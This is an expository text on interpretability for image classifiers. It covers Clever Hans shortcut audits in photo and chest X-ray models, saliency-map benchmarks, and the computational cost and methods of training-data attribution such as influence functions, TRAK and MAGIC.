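The best-known audit is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two models that classified the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

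Both models did very well on the test images, including the horses, but LRP gave very different maps for the two models. The map for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider. The map for the other model, a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Fisher vector classifiers are an older technique and aren't deep networks, so this famous case doesn't show a deep network making the mistake of relying on a source tag.

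The researchers found the tag by looking at the maps, then tested its effect by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy could not have revealed the fault, because the test photographs of horses had the same tags.

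The deep network had its own fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes an LRP map for every image of a class and automatically groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy separated the horse photographs into four groups. The model relied on horses and riders in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs.

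One group of the deep network's maps for aeroplanes highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so software had filled in the borders of the photographs, usually with plain blue around aeroplanes. The network had learned to treat this blue filling as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

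In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks using similar data and the same architecture. Their training data combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering style, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

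The first evidence of a fault was that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, in a region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the drop, but it also occurred in simpler models, and it remained when they made the labels in the two collections more alike by counting as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

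Attribution maps suggested what the networks were using instead. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

The researchers then tested some of these cues. They swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays, which shifted the network's output towards the label of the image the marker came from. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a much smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, so the network was using the patient's position.

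They also trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive ones into convincing negatives. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the new label. This technique can reveal cues that a heatmap would miss, because it changes whatever distinguishes the two collections. It can't show by itself which of those cues a classifier uses, so they also had to test the classifiers on the altered images.

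Testing a network on data from another hospital can miss some shortcuts. The patient's sex, the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam can be recognised in X-rays from different hospitals. If one of them happens to be associated with COVID-19 in both collections, a network can rely on it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They did not measure this share directly, but the inference is reasonable because the networks lost half their performance on the external data and some shortcuts still work there.

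Auditors can also look for shortcuts without heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is spread over the whole image, so a heatmap would be a poor way to find it. But each classifier detects only the kind of cue it was built for, while the heatmaps drew attention to side markers that nobody had specified in advance.

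### Maps and radiologists' markings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, asked whether saliency maps highlight the places where radiologists see disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared maps from seven methods with the first two radiologists' outlines, measuring overlap (intersection over union) and hit rate, which is how often a map's strongest point fell inside the outline.

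Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was 26.6% lower and its hit rate 29.4% lower than those of the second group of radiologists. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material.

The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Yet the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may recognise these patients by something else in the image, which would be a serious fault, or it may use the device and Grad-CAM may locate it badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell which explanation is right. The gap was largest for findings that were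 small or had complex shapes, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid would locate poorly, so the method is probably part of the problem.

Comparing a map with the regions radiologists mark therefore can't identify a fault by itself. If an X-ray network relied on side markers, a faithful map would have no overlap with those regions. A map that always marked the lungs might score well whatever the network used. To find out why the map misses the device, researchers would have to remove the device or its surroundings from the image and measure the network's output.

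*PulmoX-Net* shows how easily such a review can make a system look better than it is. Clinicians examined 100 maps from a chest X-ray classifier and judged that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review can't show whether the maps for its mistakes would look different, which a doctor would need to know. Even in these correct cases, the clinicians noted attention to artefacts in 9%.

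### Shortcuts in networks trained without labels

Many engineers no longer train a vision network from scratch. They take one that has learned general representations from a large collection of images without class labels, and train only a small classifier on top. If the representation relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may inherit it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues audited several such networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024).

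A general representation has no "cow" score to explain, so they explained the similarity between two images instead. If Φₖ(x) is the output of unit k for image x, the similarity of images x and x′ is

s(x, x′) = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, makes an LRP map Rₖ for each unit and each image, and then combines the maps. The contribution of region p in the first image together with region q in the second is

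Σₖ Rₖ(p; x) · Rₖ(q; x′)

Suppose a single unit outputs 2 for each of two X-rays, and in both images LRP assigns 1.8 of this to printed text and 0.2 to the lungs. The similarity is 2 × 2 = 4. The text in the two images accounts for 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 of it and the lungs for only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the network represents the images as similar mainly because both contain text.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on X-rays from the large American collection but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the smaller mixed one, a figure based on only 25 images. An engineer who knew where each X-ray came from could have found the problem from the error rates alone. BiLRP does not require that information,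 and its output also pointed to a possible cause.

The researchers tested a similar cue more directly in the original CLIP. BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a printed logo. When they added the logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on images with the logo returned to 85.0%.

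SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on images alone, matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. On fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels also lost 2 points, so these pictures may be somewhat harder in general, but the drop for Barlow Twins, at least, is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which teaches the networks to match different crops of the same picture. The networks can often do this using only a person in the middle of the picture.

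The researchers also examined programs that inspect products for defects. One simple program compares the pixels of a new image with those of defect-free examples. LRP showed that it relied partly on fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before inspection solved most of the problem. PatchCore, a more advanced detector based on a deep network, also got worse, but less severely.

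Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. This overstates the novelty for defect detection, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found such effects in every detector it studied.

### Why audits succeed where participants fail

Differences between the tasks explain part of the conflict. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants did learn to predict the network that relied on backgrounds, and most of them were members of the public. The audits found similar faults. A source tag, a side marker, a blue border and a logo all lie apart from the object the network is supposed to recognise, so a viewer who knows which part of the image influenced the network can guess what it used. By contrast, people had to know which property of an ear mattered in the fox task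 and which species was correct in the bird task. No audit described here used a heatmap to uncover a mistake of either kind.

Auditors also need less from a map because they can test the cues it highlights. DeGrave and colleagues used it only to find cues worth testing, and if a highlighted edge had turned out to be irrelevant, they would have lost a few hours. Participants in an experiment can't cut out a tag and run the network again, so they have to base their answer on the map itself, usually within a few minutes. A map that is right half the time can be very useful for generating hypotheses, but relying on it to accept a diagnosis can be quite dangerous.

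Specialists have knowledge that participants lack. A radiologist, for example, knows that a letter in the corner of an image has nothing to do with pneumonia. Borowski and colleagues found that expertise made no difference, but they compared people by how much they knew about neural networks, not about the subject of the images. Colin and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out users' expertise, among other things.

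Auditors can also look at many images. When someone sorts hundreds of maps into groups, a tag that appears in a fifth of horse photographs becomes easy to notice. By contrast, participants in Colin and colleagues' study studied 15 images, and those in HIVE judged predictions one image at a time.

A map may also address a different question from the user's. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that researchers rarely establish what a user wants to know. A map of everything that supports "sports car" differs from a map of what makes the network prefer "sports car" to another class, and benchmarks don't measure which of these the viewer wanted. For the foxes, participants presumably needed the second kind of map.

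Selective reporting probably makes audits look more successful than they are. Suppose 100 teams inspect maps of their networks, ten discover a fault, and only those ten publish. Readers would see only successes, although the success rate was 10%. Some of the other 90 networks may have had faults that the maps failed to reveal. A controlled experiment is less prone to this problem because it has a fixed number of participants and a baseline, and researchers can report a failure as clearly as a success. Kim and colleagues observe that researchers often support a claim of interpretability with a few example explanations. Such examples also don't show how often the explanations fail.

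The size of this selection effect is hard to estimate because nobody seems to have counted the audits that found nothing. The padding around the aeroplanes is a rare published example of a fault that an audit missed, and Lapuschkin and colleagues could report it only because another method later found it. Selection may also affect experiments with people. Borowski and colleagues counted slightly more studies with positive effects than with negative or inconclusive ones in the literature up to 2020.

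The individual findings hold, however, even if other audits went unpublished. The network classified the Ferrari as a horse when the tag was added to the image, and the COVID-19 networks responded to side markers. It is still unknown how often an engineer who inspects the maps of a faulty network will notice the fault.

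## Why predictions are easier to study than learning

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a source tag can cut the tag out of a photograph and see the new score in a fraction of a second. Finding out why the classifier came to rely on the tag takes much longer. If she thinks it happened because a fifth of the horse photographs in the training set had a tag, she has to remove those tags, retrain the classifier, and check whether it still relies on tags.

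Predictions are arguably easier to study than learning, in the narrow sense that explanations of them are easier to test. A trained network is a fixed function, so anyone with a copy can test an explanation of one of its predictions immediately by changing the image. Explaining why a network learned something depends on what would have happened with other data or another training procedure, and testing that requires training new networks. Saved copies of the weights from a single run can show when a network began to depend on grass, but not why. The fact that explanations of predictions are easier to test doesn't mean they are usually right.

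### The cost of a training run

Suppose an engineer trains a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The natural unit of cost is one forward pass, which calculates the network's output for one image. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as long again, so each image costs three units per epoch:

90 × 1,280,000 × 3 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁸

A gradient map requires the same two calculations for a single image, or three units in total. One training run therefore takes as much computation as about 115 million gradient maps. The table extends the comparison to tasks that require more computation than a gradient map.

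| Task | Forward passes | Number possible for the cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3 | 115 million |
| Integrated Gradients with 300 points | 900 | 384,000 |
| RISE with 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 86,400 |
| Covering every combination of 16 patches | 65,536 | 5,300 |
| Recording a layer's activations for all training images | 1.28 million | 270 |

Testing a network on an image with every combination of 16 patches covered is far more thorough than most engineers would attempt, yet it takes much less computation than retraining the network. Studying learning also usually requires more than one retraining run. Measuring the effect of each ImageNet picture by leaving it out would require 1.28 million runs.

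The difference in difficulty matters less for small networks, which can be trained quickly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in at most about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. This speed helps explain why so much of the evidence about learning comes from tiny images. Research on predictions sometimes requires retraining too, as in the ROAR test of attribution maps.

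### Repeatability, targets and demand

A trained network gives the same score for the same photograph every time. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the resulting error into two parts. If f is the output of a newly trained network and f̂ is a prediction of that output from the training data, then

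average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

A better method can reduce the first part, but no choice of f̂ can reduce the second, because it comes from chance differences between runs. Suppose the loss on one photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing a group of training images raises that loss by 0.1 on average. To reduce the uncertainty (two standard errors) to the size of the effect, a researcher needs 72 runs with the group and 72 without it. Some aspects of learning, such as how often a network forgets a given image, differ little between runs.

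The study of predictions also has a better-defined target. Researchers can agree on the "cow" score for a photograph, but to study learning they first have to choose what to measure. One measure that seemed natural, the mutual information between a layer and its input, turned out to be infinite or constant in many networks. Even for predictions, though, a pixel's contribution to the score is not well defined, as the conflicting attributions for two sufficient inputs showed.

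Finally, the people affected by a network mostly ask about individual decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act reflects this by giving people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't have to include an account of the system's training or an attribution map. This demand is more a reason for researchers to study predictions than something that makes predictions easier to study.

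### Estimating the influence of a training image

Training-data attribution connects questions about how a network predicts with questions about how it learns. It is used to look for the explanation of a single prediction in the training images instead of the pixels of the input image.

Give each training image i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the image is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The loss on a test photograph, L, then depends on all these weights, and the only certain way to find L for a new set of weights is to train a new network. An influence function instead estimates how L would respond to a tiny change in one weight. Koh and Liang brought this tool from robust statistics to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The formula is

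∂L/∂wᵢ = −∇ℓ(test) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

The gradient ∇ℓ(i) describes how the loss on image i changes with the network's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient into the shift in the weights that image i causes, which is larger in directions where the total loss is flatter. The gradient ∇ℓ(test) converts this shift into a change in the loss on the test photograph. A negative result means that image i helped. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

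A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the estimate. Its loss on each training example is half the squared distance between θ and the example's value. Training on the values 2, 4 and 9 sets θ to their mean, 5. H is 3, so the estimated influence of the 9 on θ is (9 − 5)/3, or 1.33, and removing the 9 should lower θ to 3.67. Retraining without it actually lowers θ to 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimated change is too small because the formula describes a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the estimated change would be off by only 0.1%.

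Deep networks cause more serious problems. A ResNet-50 has 25 million weights, so its Hessian has about 625 trillion entries and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Bacha and George (2025) explain in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that this assumption often fails in deep learning. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, so Koh and Liang added a constant to the diagonal of H, which makes the inverse usable but also changes the answer.

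Bacha and George also report that the highest-scoring images are often mislabelled or unusual, and that the same images rank highest for many different test photographs. Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning "fragile" in the title of a 2021 paper. Ilyas and Engstrom cite *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) for the deeper objection that, in deep networks, the approximations may measure something other than the effect of changing the training data.

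### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Engstrom and others introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian by brute force. The researcher trains many networks on random subsets of the training images, records each one's output for the test photograph, and fits a linear function:

output ≈ b + Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ

The coefficient βᵢ estimates how much including image i changes the output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so there are 50,000 coefficients to estimate. Without further assumptions, determining them all takes more than 50,000 training runs. Assuming that most are zero reduces this number. Researchers can reuse the same trained networks for every test photograph.

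Datamodels also have to divide credit. Suppose two training images show cows on beaches, and either one is enough for the network to recognise such cows. The network then fails on them only if both images are removed. If each subset contains a random half of the training images, the datamodel gives each image a coefficient of one half, just as Shapley values divide the credit between two sufficient inputs.

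TRAK, from 2023, replaces most of the training runs with a linear approximation. Close to its trained weights θ₀, a network behaves roughly like

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Influence formulas work well for models that are linear in their weights. TRAK applies one to this linear approximation, after using random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. With ten trained networks, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, it needs 600,000 gradients. Simon and colleagues list this kind of data attribution among the existing practical uses of deep learning theory.

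MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. Take the one-weight model again, but train it for only two steps from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step uses image A, with value 2, and moves θ to 1. The second uses image B, with value 4, and moves θ to 2.5. MAGIC works backwards from the end:

- The second step moved θ by 1.5, so B's influence is 1.5.
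- The first step moved θ by 1, but the second step halved the effect of any earlier difference in θ, so A's influence is 0.5.

Retraining confirms both numbers, since θ ends at 1 without B and at 2 without A. The influences depend on the order of the images, which the formula with the Hessian does not include. Removing both images lowers θ by 2.5, more than the 2 that their separate influences add up to, because each image's effect depends on whether the other is there.

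Training a real network takes many thousands of steps, and storing the weights after each one would use too much memory, so MAGIC saves some of them and recalculates the rest. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the starting weights and the order of the images, which removes the variance between runs. They therefore study how one particular network would have turned out with different training data, rather than how such networks turn out on average.

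To test the method, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained the network, and compared its actual loss on each test image with the predicted loss. The rank correlation averaged 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation fell when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as the example of A and B would suggest.

This is a large improvement, but it has limits. Many standard training procedures respond too erratically to small changes in the data for any such method to work, so engineers may have to modify them first. One workaround is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out whatever the network learned before then. Ilyas and Engstrom also removed images at random, whereas an engineer would more often want to know what happens if every image of a cow on grass is removed. Removing a group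 of similar images could change training much more than removing 500 random ones.

MAGIC still takes much more computation than an attribution map. For one test image on CIFAR-10, it takes three to five times as much as training the network. TRAK and another approximation, EK-FAC, were 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time hardly rises with the number of test images, while MAGIC has to repeat its whole computation for each one. If the same ratio held for the ResNet-50 in the earlier calculation, explaining one prediction with MAGIC would take as much computation as 350 to 580 million gradient maps.

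### Parts of training images

Even a correct list of influential training images leaves open what mattered in them. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, looks for the parts of each training image that influenced a prediction. It first scores a training image by comparing two gradients:

S = cos( ∇ℓ(test), ∇ℓ(train) )

The score S is close to 1 if adjusting the weights to fit the training image would also reduce the loss on the test photograph, and negative if it would increase that loss. Using the cosine removes the effect of the gradients' size, so images with unusually large gradients don't dominate the list. The method then calculates the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels and displays it as a map.

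If a training image shows both a person and a dog, the map highlights whichever one the test photograph shows. Bacha and George also added a red square to the corner of the training images with sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test photograph. No map of that photograph could have highlighted the missing square, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted it. An engineer may therefore need the training data to explain a prediction that depends on something missing from the photograph.

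The quantitative evidence is more modest. Bacha and George took CIFAR-10 images that the network had not trained on, kept only some of the pixels, and trained the network for one more step on each altered image. On average, the loss on the test image fell by 0.08 when they kept the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The map's choice was clearly better than a random one when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels. This shows that the maps find pixels that would help in the next step, but not that the same pixels shaped the network during its original training. The method takes little compute because the score S uses only the final weights, but this makes it only a substitute for studying how the network learned.

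### Hard questions about one prediction

Some questions about a single prediction are extremely hard to answer, even with unlimited access to the network. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study sufficient sets of features in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A set is sufficient for a prediction if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

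Suppose a network classifies an image as "cow" if it contains horns, or if it contains both grass and a tail, whether or not it contains sky. For an image with all four features, the smallest sufficient set is horns alone. An engineer could search for it by dropping one feature at a time and checking that the rest are still sufficient. But if she drops horns first, she ends up with grass and a tail, and misses the smaller set because she can't drop either of them. The number of sets that can't be reduced but aren't the smallest can grow exponentially with the number of features.

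In the global version of the problem, the goal is to find a set of features that determines the prediction for every possible image. In this example, the set is horns, grass and tail. Bassan and colleagues prove that exactly one global set can't be reduced further, so dropping features one at a time always finds it, regardless of the order. The table shows how they classify five problems for neural networks with on/off features. The single-image result for the third problem comes from a 2020 paper by Barceló and others.

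| Problem | For one image | For all images |
|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| What share of possible completions keeps the prediction? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

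A problem solvable in polynomial time has a reasonably fast solution. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, the engineer has to search through the possible sets and solve a coNP problem for each one. The class Π₂ᴾ consists of the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped. Most computer scientists believe that both classes contain problems harder than any in coNP.

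Engineers most often test whether a feature is necessary for a prediction, meaning that changing it alone can change the answer. This is easy to test, and for an on/off feature it takes one extra forward pass. Occlusion is a version of the same test. Finding the smallest part of an image that guarantees the answer "cow" is harder, so methods that search for small masks try a few replacements for the hidden pixels instead of all of them.

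These results show that a single prediction is not always easier to explain than the whole network. They don't show that learning is easier to explain than predictions, because even the results for all images concern one trained network with fixed weights. They also describe the worst case, and whether one image or all images is harder to explain depends on the model and the problem. For linear models, finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for one image but coNP-complete for all images.

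An explanation that is easy to produce can still be wrong. Some attribution maps barely change when researchers scramble the network's weights, and for some questions about a network's behaviour, complete and linear methods can't guarantee better results than random guessing. The engineer's main advantage is that she can easily check a map by changing the image, but many people who use maps never do.

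### Simple rules and complicated results

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that studying learning may be the better way to understand neural networks. An engineer can write down the architecture, the loss and the update rule in about a page of code, and stochastic gradient descent takes only one line of it. The trained network, however, may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. A complete account of one ResNet-50 prediction, for example, would involve 25 million weights.

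The update rule that trains a network is short, but its consequences can be hard to work out. The rule is the same whether a network learns to recognise cows by their horns or by the grass around them, so the difference must come from the images, the architecture and the random initial weights. An explanation of what the network learned therefore has to include the images as well as the rule, and a million photographs have no short description. Researchers usually have to run the rule on the images to find out what the network will learn.

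In some simplified networks they can calculate the result instead. Simon and colleagues describe a solution that Saxe and others published in 2014 for deep networks without activation functions. With suitable starting weights and idealised inputs, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently. For two layers, the strength a with which the network has learned a pattern follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

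where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern with s = 4 reaches half its final strength at about t = 1.0, and one with s = 1 at about t = 3.5, when the first is practically complete. If grass predicted the label four times as strongly as the outline of the animal, the network would learn grass first. This is a real explanation of learning, with no need for a rerun, but only for networks far simpler than an image classifier.

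Simon and colleagues want to extend such results into a theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and the study of units and circuits in trained networks to biology. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as how error falls as networks grow, rather than the role of each weight. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by noting that deep learning's success is recent and that other major sciences also took decades to develop.

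Their strongest practical example is the learning rate. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, but theorists have worked out how to rescale the settings so that it stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. If more of what happens in small training runs carried over to large ones, the cost argument against studying learning would be much weaker.

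So far, however, mostly settings and average performance carry over. Simon and colleagues accept that a quantitative theory of this kind will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and note how hard it would be to write a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. Their theory could succeed completely and still not explain why one network learned to rely on grass. Learning may be easier than predictions to describe in broad outline, but it remains harder to explain in the particular cases that engineers and users ask about.

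### The position of what a network has learned

What a network has learned is harder to study than how it makes a single prediction, but easier than how it learns. The weights are fixed, so a researcher can switch off a unit and measure the effect without retraining. But she has to repeat this for many images, because a unit that matters for cows in pastures may be irrelevant for cows in barns. Recording one layer's activations for all of ImageNet's training images takes about 1/270 of the computation of a training run, which is much more than an attribution map requires but still feasible.

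The concepts a network encodes are a less clear target for study than a prediction. There is no list of the concepts it might encode, and searching for more directions gives finer concepts. The network doesn't change, but training a sparse autoencoder on it twice can give different lists of concepts, so using this tool involves some of the same difficulties as studying learning.
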